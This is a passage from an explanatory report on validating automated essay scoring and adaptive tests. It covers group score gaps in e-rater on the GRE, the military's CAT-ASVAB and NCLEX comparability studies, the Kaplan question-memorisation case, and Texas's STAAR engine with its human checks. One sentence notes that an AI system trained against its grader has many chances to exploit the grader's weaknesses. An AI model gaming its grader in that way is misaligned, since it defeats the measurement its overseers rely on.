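| China (mainland) | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | 0.09 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | 0.02 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
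| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |

The overall average almost completely hid the gap for China. Candidates there wrote about 4% of the roughly 101,000 issue essays in the sample, so an extra 0.45 points for each raised the overall average by less than 0.02. Developers also normally fit the scoring formula so that the engine's average equals the readers' average. If the formula scores one group too high, it must score others slightly too low. An overall SMD near zero is therefore nearly guaranteed, and is very weak evidence that an engine treats groups alike.

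Bridgeman and his colleagues suspected that coaching schools in mainland China were teaching candidates to memorise long passages of general, grammatical text. A human reader marks such passages down for missing the point of the question, but e-rater gave credit for their grammar and structure. Perelman suggests another cause. Mandarin has no articles, and grammar checkers miss many mistakes with "a" and "the". In one study he cites, ETS's software found only about 40% of article errors.

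The figures for Taiwan favour the coaching explanation. Mandarin is the main language there too, but e-rater's average score was slightly below the human readers'. The gap for China was also smaller on argument essays, where memorised text is harder to fit in. Neither fact proves that coaching was the cause. If it was, real candidates were already preparing text that e-rater scored higher than human readers did.

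### Deciding which scorer is wrong

A gap between an engine's scores and human readers' scores doesn't show which are wrong. Zhang lists stereotyping as a common error among human readers, whose impression of a group can affect how they judge its members. If e-rater gives a group higher scores than readers do, the readers may be prejudiced. Equal averages don't rule out prejudice either, since an engine can reproduce the prejudices of its human readers.

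One way to find out is to have experts rescore the disputed essays. ETS asked five experts to do this for 403 essays with very large gaps between human and e-rater scores, written by candidates from China and Taiwan and by African American candidates. ETS concluded from their review that e-rater was too lenient about language errors, overvalued length and occasionally undervalued content. This conclusion fits the issue essays from China, which were longer than average and had more errors. The review is weaker as an independent check, because expert readers apply the same rubric as ordinary readers and may share their prejudices.

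Evidence from outside the test avoids this problem. In the study of 1,700 prospective graduate students, the researchers also collected coursework and had trained readers grade it. One human reader's score on a test essay correlated at 0.31 with those grades, and e-rater's score at 0.24. The correlations with professors' grades for the same coursework were 0.13 and 0.12. The human reader's score predicted how students wrote elsewhere better than e-rater's did, though only slightly better when measured by professors' grades, and neither predicted it well. When ETS evaluated a later version of e-rater for live use, e-rater's scores generally correlated better than human scores with outside measures such as undergraduate grades.

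An outside comparison is most useful when researchers make it for each group separately. Perelman's *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, part of a dispute over machine scoring in Australia, cites a 2012 study of essays from the college placement test ACCUPLACER. African American and Hispanic students later earned higher portfolio and course grades than the engine's scores predicted. Course grades have biases of their own, but teachers are unlikely to have favoured exactly the students whom the engine marked down.

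### How far the defence holds

Supporters of machine scoring reasonably argue that these findings sound worse than they are, because no real candidate writes pure nonsense. The 434,656 real essays support this, since the BABEL filter flagged only about one in 4,800, and human readers had already marked nearly all of those as bad. But candidates can also gain an advantage by memorising paragraphs or adding padding, which a filter trained on BABEL is unlikely to detect.

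Human readers reward length too. While setting the word limit for e-rater, ETS found that 35% of issue essays and 74% of argument essays between 800 and 1,000 words had received a 6. Many of those essays were presumably very good, so we can't tell from these figures how much length itself contributed. Readers also stop rewarding length when the extra text is obviously empty, as they did with the 37 repetitions. Padding may work on one tired reader and annoy the next, and candidates can't choose who reads their essay. But a trick that works on an engine works for everyone who learns it until the developer changes the engine, so a coaching school can sell it. Candidates get few chances to practise against the real scorer, while an AI system trained against its grader gets an enormous number.

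The best defence is that a second reader limits the damage. After finding the gap for China, ETS decided to use e-rater on the GRE only to check a human score, and to call in another person whenever the two scores differed by more than half a point. In its simulations, this policy left no worrying differences between groups. The policy also reduced the savings, since 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays would still need more than one human reading.

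ETS's accounts of the arrangement differ. Wendler and Bridgeman describe e-rater as a check whose score never counts, but Perelman quotes an ETS web page from 2020 that says the final score is the average of the human and e-rater scores when they closely agree. If the permitted gap was still half a point, e-rater could change an essay's score by up to a quarter of a point.

This protection disappears when an engine scores alone. Without human readers, candidates in mainland China would have gained the full 0.45 points on average. Powers and colleagues warned of this in 2001, presenting their results as ways e-rater might fail if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test. According to Aull, the engine alone determines the writing score on ACCUPLACER, so no human reader could correct the low scores that African American and Hispanic students received.

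Having humans read only the essays that the scoring system flags does not fully replace a second reader. The 2014 version of e-rater flagged none of the BABEL essays, so no human would have read them under this rule.

### Essay scorers built on language models

An engine built on a language model should be less likely to give BABEL's strings of unrelated words a high score, but developers still have to test each engine for this. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Derrick Higgins and Michael Heilman altered short answers by lengthening them, adding words from the question or adding general academic vocabulary, then ran them through three leading open-source engines. Some of these simple changes had large effects, which varied greatly between engines. Higgins and Heilman concluded that nobody could estimate an engine's vulnerability from its design alone.

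Candidates can now also ask a chatbot for a fluent essay on a likely topic and memorise it. *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments* (2023) notes that only five years earlier even an untrained reader could easily recognise a machine-written essay. An engine and a human reader might both give the memorised essay a 6, and their agreement would not reveal that the score is weak evidence of the candidate's own writing ability. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable. ETS has other defences that don't depend on who or what wrote the essay. Its software looks for passages that closely match another candidate's essay, and its newer GRE questions require a specific response, such as identifying an argument's unstated assumptions, so that a general memorised answer fits badly.

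A new scoring engine still has to be checked separately for each group of students. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained the language model XLNet to score students' persuasive essays. It performed well on QWK, SMD and exact agreement, and they then compared its scores with human scores by gender, ethnicity and whether the student was still learning English. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* applies the same kind of test to ChatGPT-4o, using about 24,000 argumentative essays from American middle and high schools. The two scorers could become biased in different ways, so a good result for one is little reassurance about the other. XLNet learned from human scores and can reproduce the readers' habits, while a general chatbot may score second-language writers harshly or leniently because of the text and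 feedback used in its original training.

The groups must also be narrow enough that averaging doesn't hide a large gap. Both studies record whether a student is an English learner, a category that covers people with many first languages and very different schooling. In the GRE data from 2009 and 2010, the gap was 0.45 points for candidates from China and below 0.1 for each of India, Korea, Japan and Taiwan. Combining the five groups would have produced an average gap of 0.17.

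## Showing that an adaptive test gives the same scores as the test it replaces

Most adaptive tests use multiple-choice questions, so nobody disputes which answers are right, whereas a scoring engine and a human reader can disagree about an essay. But each candidate answers different questions, so the number of right answers doesn't mean much by itself. During a changeover, some candidates may take the adaptive test while others take the old paper test for the same jobs or licences. The organisation then has to establish comparability, which means that scores from the two versions are interchangeable.

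### How an adaptive test works

Adaptive tests generally rely on item response theory, a family of formulas that predict the chance of a right answer from a person's ability and the properties of the question. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, where 0 is usually about average. If a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the person's ability is one unit higher and to 88% if two units higher. Test makers find the difficulties in advance by trying the questions on many people, a step called calibration.

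The test begins by treating the candidate as average. After each answer, the software finds the ability that best fits all the answers so far, along with a starting assumption that most people are near the average. (Without that assumption, a single right answer would imply infinite ability.) It then picks the unused question that will provide the most information about someone of that ability. Under the Rasch model, this is the question whose difficulty is closest to the estimate. The first four steps might go like this:

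| Question | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Right | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Right | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.7 | Wrong | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.4 | Right | 0.69 |

Each answer moves the estimate a little less than the one before, because the software has more evidence to weigh it against.

A question's information is the chance of a right answer times the chance of a wrong one. It is greatest when both are 50%, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Twenty questions at that level give a total of 5. The standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate, is 1 divided by the square root of the total, or 0.45. If the questions are two units too easy or too hard, the chances are 88% and 12%, and each question gives only about 0.105. The candidate would have to answer about 48 of them for the same precision. Very strong and very weak candidates benefit most from an adaptive test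 because a paper test gives them the most questions that are far too easy or too hard.

Finally, the test needs a stopping rule. It can end after a fixed number of questions, when the standard error is small enough, or when the candidate has clearly passed or failed.

Many tests use a more complicated formula, because people can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions and some questions separate strong from weak candidates better than others:

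chance of a right answer = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *c* is the chance that a very weak candidate guesses right, and *a* is the question's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. Under this formula, a question with high discrimination can be the most informative even if another question's difficulty is closer to the candidate's ability.

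### Why different questions can give comparable scores

An adaptive test's scores estimate how each person would have done on the same questions, which addresses the objection that it is unfair to compare people who answered different ones. Suppose two candidates each get 10 out of 20 right, one on questions of difficulty −1 and the other on questions of difficulty +1. Counting right answers would make them equal, but the Rasch model estimates their abilities at about −1 and +1, and predicts that the second candidate would have got about 18 of the easier questions right.

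Paper tests also give people different questions, since test makers print several forms to prevent copying, but an adaptive test depends much more on its statistical model. Its estimates of ability are right only if the recorded difficulties are correct, if they hold for all kinds of candidates, and if one ability explains most of the results. A leaked question is also easier than its recorded difficulty for anyone who has seen it, so those people get scores that are too high. Test makers need evidence on these points, and the US military spent more than a decade collecting it.

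### The US military's adaptive test

The Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) is a set of tests, in subjects from arithmetic to car repair, that helps decide who may enlist and which jobs they may train for. All the services began using one paper version in 1976, and people soon suspected its questions were leaking. According to the Defense Manpower Data Center's *CAT-ASVAB Technical Bulletin #1* (2006), applicants could earn bonuses and better jobs with high scores, and recruiters had targets for high-scoring recruits, so both had reasons to share questions. Congress held hearings, and an adaptive test was one proposed solution.

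The Navy's research office had funded work on adaptive testing since the 1960s, and the services' own laboratories took it up in the 1970s. A joint project began in January 1979. The foreword to *CATBOOK Computerized Adaptive Testing*, a history of the project by Sands, Waters and McBride (1999), describes how the project gained urgency by accident. In 1984 Lieutenant General E. A. Chavarrie was due to tell a conference in Munich that the American test was five years away. The day before, he saw German applicants taking an enlistment test on computers. He changed his speech to promise the American test three years sooner, not knowing that the German one wasn't adaptive.

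By then, researchers had tried an experimental version on 7,518 recruits bound for 23 military jobs. It predicted success in training as well as the paper test did, with about 40% fewer questions. But many of its questions came from old paper forms, so the military needed a new question pool. Military leaders also insisted that the new test match or exceed the paper test before they would use it.

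Researchers had calibrated the new questions on paper, but a question might be harder on a screen. To check whether this affected scores, they calibrated questions in four subjects both ways and scored nearly 1,000 people twice, once with each set of values. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.96 to 0.98, so calibrating on paper instead of on screen made little difference.

### Reliability and what the test measured

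In 1988 and 1989, researchers randomly assigned 2,090 male Navy recruits in San Diego to take either two forms of the adaptive test or two forms of the paper test, five weeks apart. Many recruits did not return for the second test, and the researchers excluded some who seemed not to be trying. That left 687 in each group for the main analysis.

The first two columns of figures below show how well scores on the two forms correlated. The last column shows the correlation between the adaptive test and the paper test that the recruits had taken to enlist, corrected for measurement error. Random errors in either test lower the correlation even when both measure the same ability, so researchers divide it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In General Science, for example, one adaptive form correlated at 0.83 with the enlistment test, and the reliabilities were 0.86 and 0.78.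 The corrected figure is 0.83 ÷ √(0.86 × 0.78), or about 1.01. An estimate can exceed 1 by chance, even though a true correlation can't.

| Subject | Two adaptive forms | Two paper forms | Adaptive and paper, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Science | 0.84 | 0.74 | 1.01 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| Word Knowledge | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Paragraph Comprehension | 0.54 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
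| Auto and Shop Information | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Mathematics Knowledge | 0.88 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Mechanical Comprehension | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Electronics Information | 0.73 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| Numerical Operations | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Coding Speed | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The computer version was significantly more reliable in seven of the ten subjects and no less reliable in the others. The adaptive tests were about half as long as the paper ones. Only Coding Speed had a corrected correlation significantly below 1. Like Numerical Operations, it measured how fast people worked and was not adaptive, so every recruit with the same form got the same questions. Some recruits had trouble understanding the Coding Speed instructions on the screen, whereas administrators of the paper test often worked through examples with recruits.

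This is strong evidence that most of the adaptive tests measured the same abilities as the paper ones, at least among male recruits. The evidence is weaker for Paragraph Comprehension, where the corrected figure has a standard error of 0.08 and neither version was very reliable.

Researchers then checked whether the adaptive test predicted technical school grades as well as the paper test did. They randomly assigned Navy recruits at Great Lakes, Illinois, to one version or the other and later collected their final grades. About 4,120 recruits in each group completed their courses. After the researchers corrected for the Navy having already turned away low scorers, the main enlistment score correlated with grades at 0.63 for the adaptive test and 0.62 for the paper test. Auto and Shop Information scores had a lower correlation with grades on the adaptive test, at 0.31 against 0.43. The researchers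 attributed this to chance, which is reasonable because only two of their 48 comparisons were statistically significant, both barely, though the same subject later caused a different problem.

### Equating the two versions

An adaptive test produces an ability estimate such as −0.3, but the military had based its entry requirements on the number of right answers on the paper test. The researchers equated the two tests, finding the score on one that corresponds to each score on the other. They used the equipercentile method, which matches scores that the same share of people reach.

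In Paragraph Comprehension, about 21% of applicants scored 9 or lower on paper, and another 10% scored exactly 10. On one adaptive form, about 21% had estimates below −0.438, and the next 10% had estimates between −0.438 and −0.164, so an applicant whose estimate fell in that range received a score of 10. The method keeps the share of applicants who qualify the same, so neither version is an easier way into the military overall. The results puzzled recruiters, and some asked how a 16-question test could give a score of 35.

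People try harder when a test counts, so the researchers wanted to equate the adaptive and paper tests using applicants whose results mattered. But they couldn't use adaptive scores to admit anyone until they had equated them. In 1988, they had about 8,000 applicants take an adaptive or paper test that did not count, followed by a paper test that did. They used the results to make a provisional conversion table so that adaptive scores could count. From September 1990 to April 1992, they randomly assigned another 10,379 applicants to an adaptive or paper test that counted, and used those results to make the final table.

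The services select people for jobs by adding up scores from several subjects, so the researchers also compared 31 of these totals. Only the total for Navy engineering jobs differed clearly between the adaptive and paper tests. About 70% of applicants reached its cut-off on the adaptive forms, compared with 67% on paper.

An adaptive test can match the paper test's scores for applicants as a whole but not for each group. In Auto and Shop Information, women who took the adaptive test averaged 42.1, while women who took the paper test averaged 44.4, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Black applicants scored 0.7 points higher on the adaptive version.

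The researchers traced the women's gap partly to reading. Women knew less than men about cars and tools on average, but the difference in reading was much smaller. The paper questions required more reading, which made up for some of the difference in knowledge. Across five versions of the test, women generally scored higher when the text was harder. The adaptive test was also more precise, which tends to widen a real difference between groups.

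The adaptive version may therefore have measured people's knowledge of cars better while still putting women at a disadvantage compared with women who took the paper version. If reading ability helps students in technical school, this could also explain why the adaptive version predicted grades less well. The researchers estimated that among 7,500 applicants, three female Navy recruits would lose their assigned jobs because of the gap. The effect is small, but the estimate left out women in the other services.

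Equating also has to be repeated when the equipment changes. The military equated its test again before replacing obsolete computers. A developer might similarly have to re-equate an AI grader after changing its version. A separate study of 3,062 young people found no significant differences in average scores on the nine adaptive tests across 13 combinations of computer, screen and keyboard.

### Limiting how often people see a question

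An adaptive test that always picks the most informative question is easy to leak. Everyone starts with the same estimated ability and so gets the same first question. The second is one of two, depending on the first answer. A few excellent questions appear often, while others in the pool are hardly used.

J. B. Sympson and Rebecca Hetter developed a way to limit this for the military in 1985. Suppose the software would pick a certain question for 80% of candidates, but the test maker wants no more than a third of all candidates to see it. The question gets a control value of 0.333 ÷ 0.80, or 0.42. Whenever the software picks the question, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.42 or less, the candidate sees the question. Otherwise the software sets it aside for that candidate and tries the next best one. About a third of candidates (80% × 0.42) therefore see it.

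The replacement questions then appear more often and may need limits too, so the researchers repeated the calculation on 1,900 simulated candidates until the results settled. For Arithmetic Reasoning, the share of candidates who saw the most common question fell from 100% to 56%, then 40%, and finally about 36%. There were two adaptive forms, so a limit of a third on each meant about a sixth of all applicants would see a given question. This matched the paper test, which had six forms in use at once. The limits reduced precision only a little in Arithmetic Reasoning and somewhat more in Paragraph Comprehension for people of average ability.

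The method limits the share of all candidates who see a question. But a hard question goes mainly to strong candidates, so far more than a third of them could see it. A strong candidate who gets questions from a strong friend could therefore benefit more than the overall limit suggests.

The designers closed another loophole in the scoring. Because the software starts by assuming a candidate is average, a weak candidate could have answered one or two questions, stopped, and received a nearly average score. The final scoring rule treats unfinished questions as if the candidate had guessed at random, which removes the advantage of stopping early.

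### From a field trial to all entrance stations

The military did not accept the adaptive test on good statistics alone. A 1988 study had questioned whether the test was worth its cost, and around 1990 most of the people involved thought the programme should pause until results from other new tests were ready. Support grew after recruiting managers saw the test in use. A field trial began in June 1992 at four entrance stations and one smaller site, where the adaptive test replaced the paper one for all applicants.

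The Los Angeles station joined the trial unexpectedly after a fire during the 1992 riots left it unable to score paper tests. It had been busing applicants to San Diego, and with the adaptive test it could send only those who had qualified. The trial also showed that a station needed only about one computer for every two applicants in its largest session, because people could start at different times and finished sooner.

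The Defense Manpower Data Center reports questionnaire results from 1,550 applicants at the trial sites and 1,497 at sites with paper tests. Those who took the adaptive test rated it slightly better for fairness and length, but slightly worse for difficulty and anxiety. The worse ratings are understandable, since an adaptive test gives strong candidates harder questions than they are used to. Some recruiters heard from strong candidates that the test was very hard and concluded that their applicants would do better on paper.

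A Defense Department committee approved the test for all entrance stations in May 1993, but the changeover had to wait for new computers. Sands and colleagues date the test's introduction at 65 stations to October 1996.

### The nursing licence exam

Nurses in the United States must pass the NCLEX to get a licence. In 1986 the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which runs the exam, set up a committee to look into adaptive testing. It approved development in 1988, and delegates from the state boards voted to adopt the adaptive exam in 1991. In a video history by NCSBN (2018), one participant remembers people asking why nursing had to be first "to jump off the cliff". The adaptive exam began on 1 April 1994.

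Before that, the council ran a large beta test to separate two changes that would otherwise have happened together. It compared a one-day exam with the traditional two-day exam, and an adaptive exam with a fixed exam on a computer. *Repeater Patterns on NCLEX using CAT versus NCLEX using Paper-and-Pencil Testing* (Gorham and Bontempo, 1996) reports that the adaptive exam was comparable with the paper one, but gives no figures from the beta test.

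The NCLEX has a different stopping rule from the ASVAB because it only has to decide whether a candidate passes. In the version used from 1994 to 1996, everyone answered at least 60 scored questions. The test then stopped once the candidate's estimated ability was more than 1.65 standard errors from the pass mark. With 60 perfectly targeted Rasch questions, the standard error would be 0.26, so the estimate would have to be more than 0.43 from the pass mark. A candidate with an estimate 0.6 above the pass mark would finish after 60 questions, while one with an estimate 0.2 above it would continue. If five hours ran out first, the candidate passed only if the estimate had been above the pass mark after every one of the last 60 questions.

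A margin of 1.65 standard errors is meant to limit the risk of a wrong decision to about 5%. But the software repeats the check after every question, which gives an unlucky run of answers more chances to end the test. The risk for someone very close to the pass mark is therefore higher than 5%.

Gorham and Bontempo studied registered-nurse candidates who failed and tried again, before and after the change:

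| Attempt | Paper: candidates | Paper: passed | Adaptive: candidates | Adaptive: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 43,847 | 52.9% | 19,119 | 52.8% |
| Third | 16,451 | 36.9% | 4,314 | 39.3% |
| Fourth | 8,517 | 31.8% | 996 | 30.7% |
| Fifth | 4,612 | 18.8% | 218 | 19.7% |

The pass rates on the second attempt are almost identical. The difference on the third is small, though larger than chance would normally produce with so many candidates. The adaptive exam was therefore probably not much easier or harder for people who had failed.

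They are weaker evidence that the same people would have passed both exams, because the researchers compared candidates from different years, and two exams can pass equal shares of candidates while passing different individuals. The average correlation between scores on different attempts was also lower on the adaptive exam (0.42) than on the paper exam (0.69). Gorham and Bontempo attribute this to the larger standard errors of adaptive scores. That makes sense, because an exam that stops as soon as the result is clear may measure a very weak candidate only roughly. The decision to fail that candidate can still be right, but the score would be a poor guide to how much they had improved between attempts.

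### How Kaplan memorised the GRE

The GRE had a more public failure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 22 people in 1994 to take the computer version in nine cities and memorise as many questions as they could. They then compared notes. FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, says in *ETS and Test Cheating* that Kaplan showed ETS parts of 200 questions.

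The paper GRE had been much harder to exploit. It was given four times a year with new questions each time, whereas the computer version ran almost every day and reused many questions (Los Angeles Times, 1994). "We don't have an infinite supply of questions," said Nancy Cole, the president of ETS. Adaptive selection was supposed to help by giving people different questions, but Kaplan's staff were probably all strong candidates, so the software would have given them many of the same hard ones.

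Large question pools are expensive. Education Week's *The Test No One Needs* (1995), a critical commentary, put the cost of the adaptive GRE at roughly double that of the paper version. ETS therefore had a financial reason to reuse questions, even though reuse undermined the scores.

ETS suspended the computer test until 3 January 1995 and sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994) reported that ETS had no evidence that students had cheated this way. In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995), an ETS official said there was "no chance" that students could have cheated by memorising questions, because the pools were so large. The official still promised more pools, hundreds of new questions and more scrambling. Cole later admitted in a deposition, cited by FairTest, that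 one or two good memorisers could have given a substantial advantage to someone who took the test after them.

The lawsuit ended in January 1998. Viadero (1998) reports that Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again. The agreement did not stop students from doing the same. By 1999 the GRE and the GMAT were available only on computer (Education Week, 1999), so many more people were seeing the same pools of questions.

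The problem returned on a larger scale in the 2001–02 academic year, when students in China, South Korea and Taiwan posted memorised questions on websites. An unknown number improved their verbal scores dramatically, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002). ETS went back to paper tests in those places. FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* says test makers claimed to have enlarged their question pools and changed them more often after 1994, but had offered no proof. The events of 2002 suggest that any changes ETS had made were not enough to protect a test offered six days a week to people who could share questions online.

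Kaplan found this weakness by attacking the test, much as ETS later found e-rater's weaknesses by inviting people to trick it. Better statistics would not have revealed the problem. A test whose questions have leaked can still appear highly reliable, because candidates who have memorised the answers do consistently well.

### When early mistakes cost too much

In 2000 ETS found that the online GRE had produced unreliable scores for a few thousand people, and ETS offered them a free retest. Critics had suspected such a problem for years. An official of the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, complained in the Daily Bruin (1995) that the first few questions counted too much.

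The statisticians Hua-Hua Chang and Zhiliang Ying later explained how an adaptive test can underrate people who start badly. Software that always picks the most informative question tends to use the questions with the highest discrimination first. When the software calculates the score, each answer pulls the estimate up or down by the question's discrimination times the gap between the answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the predicted chance of a right answer.

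Suppose a nervous candidate with a true ability of 2 misses an opening question of difficulty 0 and discrimination 2. If we ignore guessing, the candidate had a 98% chance of getting it right, so the mistake pulls the estimate down by 2 × 0.98 = 1.96. Later questions have lower discrimination, so right answers count for less. A right answer to a question with difficulty 1 and discrimination 0.5, which the candidate has a 38% chance of missing, pulls the estimate up by only 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19. The candidate would have to get about ten of these right in a row to cancel the first mistake, and a short test may end before that happens.

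Average accuracy can hide this problem because most people don't stumble at the start. Test makers can reduce it by saving the most discriminating questions until the estimate is more accurate. This also means fewer people see the same questions, since candidates' estimated scores differ more by then. Test makers can also give early answers less weight, or make the test longer so that candidates have more time to recover.

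In 2011 ETS changed the GRE to adapt between sections instead of after every question. A candidate's results on the first section determine the difficulty of the next, so one early mistake matters less. Candidates can also go back and change their answers within a section. The test loses some precision because the software can no longer match each question to the candidate.

### Adaptive tests and US school law

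American states had a legal problem as well as a statistical one. The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, required states to measure pupils against the standards for their grade. An adaptive test might give a struggling ten-year-old questions meant for eight-year-olds. These would measure the child's ability more precisely but give little direct evidence of whether the child had learned what the state expected of ten-year-olds. Federal officials were therefore reluctant to count such tests, and Oregon had to get approval for its adaptive version.

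The concern was reasonable, because a precise estimate of a pupil's general ability in mathematics does not show that the pupil has studied fractions. A state can address this concern by requiring the software to cover every topic for the grade while adapting the difficulty within each topic. The military had done something similar in its General Science test, where the software picked questions from life science, physical science and chemistry in a fixed order.

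The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 explicitly allowed states to use adaptive tests and to include questions from above or below a pupil's grade. States must still use the tests to determine whether pupils meet the standards for the grade they are enrolled in.

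## Running a scoring engine and correcting its errors

The GRE's leaked questions and unreliable scores came to light only after the test was in use. A scoring engine also needs monitoring once it is in use, because students write different answers every year and the software can develop faults that no trial revealed. Texas has published a detailed account of how it checks the engine that scores its STAAR school tests. Cambium Assessment built the engine, and human readers score the answers the system sends them.

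### One essay through the Texas system

Suppose a seventh-grader wrote a 300-word essay for the reading and language arts test in April 2024. Under the rubric, each reader gave 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions, such as grammar and spelling. The state reported the sum of two readers' scores, so the essay could earn up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions.

Before scoring, the software gave an automatic zero to any essay that had fewer than nine words, was mostly in Spanish, repeated the same text over and over, or copied at least 80% of its text from the test. By the Texas Education Agency's figures, about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of third-graders' essays received these zeros. No human read them during normal scoring. The random human check apparently left them out too, since it covered 9% of all essays, which is a tenth of the 90% that remained.

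The seventh-grader's essay passed this stage, and the engine scored it. The engine combined two models, one trained to predict the first reader's score and the other to predict the second reader's. Each model gave a probability for every possible score. For ideas, they might have produced these:

| Score for ideas | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

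The two scores can add up to 4 as 1 + 3, 2 + 2 or 3 + 1, so the probability of a 4 is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.44. The probability of a 5 is 0.33, and every other total is less likely. The engine therefore gave the essay a 4, even though the probability of a different total was 0.56.

The system sent a random sample of about a tenth of the scored answers to human readers. It also sent unusual answers to expert readers. These included essays with many words that were not in the engine's training data, very short essays that scored above the minimum, and essays on which the two models' scores differed by more than a point.

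The system also calculated a confidence level for each score. Cambium had compared the engine's scores with human scores on answers kept out of training, then fitted a formula that used the engine's probabilities for each possible score to predict whether the two would match. The tenth of answers with the lowest confidence went to human readers. An essay with a 44% chance of a 4 and a 33% chance of a 5 might well have been among them.

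Two people read each essay without seeing the engine's score, and an expert decided the score if their scores differed by more than a point. If the two readers gave the seventh-grader 2 and 3 for ideas, the official score was 5, replacing the engine's 4.

A few days after testing ended, Cambium retrained the engine on human scores from the random sample and then rescored every answer. The engine had been trained to score the essay questions using a 2022 field test, and retraining adjusted it to how students wrote and readers marked in 2024. State officials say that the engine does not learn from one answer to the next. Retraining is consistent with that because it changes the engine for all students at once. The retrained engine also produced new confidence ratings, and answers that either version had rated low went to human readers. This raised the share of answers sent to readers for low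 confidence from 10% to about 16%.

Cambium could use only the human scores that arrived in time. For the tenth-grade essay, it had 2,515 of these scores, or 6% of the random sample. The agency has since said it wants readers to return scores sooner so that retraining can happen earlier.

### What the state's study found

The system scored 9.7 million answers that spring. The engine alone determined about 72% of the scores, and humans determined the rest. The table gives average results for the 16 short-answer questions, which were worth one or two points each. The engine's columns compare its scores with the final human scores.

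| Short answers | Exact: two readers | Exact: engine | QWK: two readers | QWK: engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% | 0.69 | 0.61 |

On a random sample of answers, the engine agreed with the human score slightly more often than two readers agreed with each other. On the low-confidence answers it did clearly worse than a second reader, so the confidence ratings identified answers that needed a human reader. Readers also agreed with each other less on these answers, which suggests that many were hard for anyone to score.

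The flags did not catch every doubtful answer. The engine differed from the human score on 12.9% of the random sample and on 27.5% of the low-confidence answers, which made up a little under a fifth of the answers it might otherwise have scored alone. These figures imply that a human would have given a different score to roughly one in ten of the short answers that the engine did score alone. Two human readers differed on 15% of all short answers, so the engine was not necessarily wrong whenever it differed from a human.

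Essay scores were less exact. On the seven-point scale for ideas, the engine matched the human total on 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade, and differed by at least two points on 7% to 13%. Its QWK on the same essays was 0.86 to 0.92. An engine with excellent agreement statistics could therefore still give a student near a cut-off a point or two more or less than a human would.

The agency said that every question met its criteria, which is true of the full random sample. But one tenth-grade short-answer question missed a criterion on the answers that Cambium had kept out of training. The engine matched the final human score on 77.0% of those answers, while two readers agreed with each other on 84.1%. That gap of 7.1 percentage points exceeded the agency's limit of 5.25. On the full random sample, the gap was 4.6 points, so the question passed.

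Neither sample gives an unbiased test. The agency acknowledges in a footnote that two readers had agreed on the scores for most of the answers it had for retraining. The answers kept out of training came from the same batch, so they were easier to score than average, and the engine's results on them probably overstate its accuracy. The full random sample includes the harder answers, but about a quarter of its short answers had been used for retraining. Cambium could have avoided both problems by setting aside a random part of the whole sample before retraining.

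Cambium also fitted the confidence formula to the same mostly agreed answers, so there were relatively few disputed answers to help it predict when the engine goes wrong. The results on low-confidence answers show that the formula still worked, but it might have worked better if fitted to a more typical set.

Some of the engine's errors in essay scoring cancelled out. For conventions in seventh grade, one of the two models averaged 1.15 while the readers averaged 0.96, a standardized difference of 0.23, which is above the limit of 0.15. The other model scored slightly too low, so the combined score was within the limit. This is acceptable because students receive only the combined score, but the agency should keep checking the models separately in case both drift in the same direction.

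The agency also compared results for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, students from poor families, and students still learning English. Nearly every question met the criteria for every group. One of the eight two-point questions missed a criterion for boys, and one did for English learners. But the agency allowed each group's average score to differ by up to 0.15, its general limit, instead of the stricter 0.10 that is common for groups. On one third-grade question, the engine scored all seven groups higher than the readers did, by 0.11 to 0.15, which would have exceeded the stricter limit every time. Since the differences were similar, the engine was lenient in general and did not favour one group.

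### Rescoring requests in Texas

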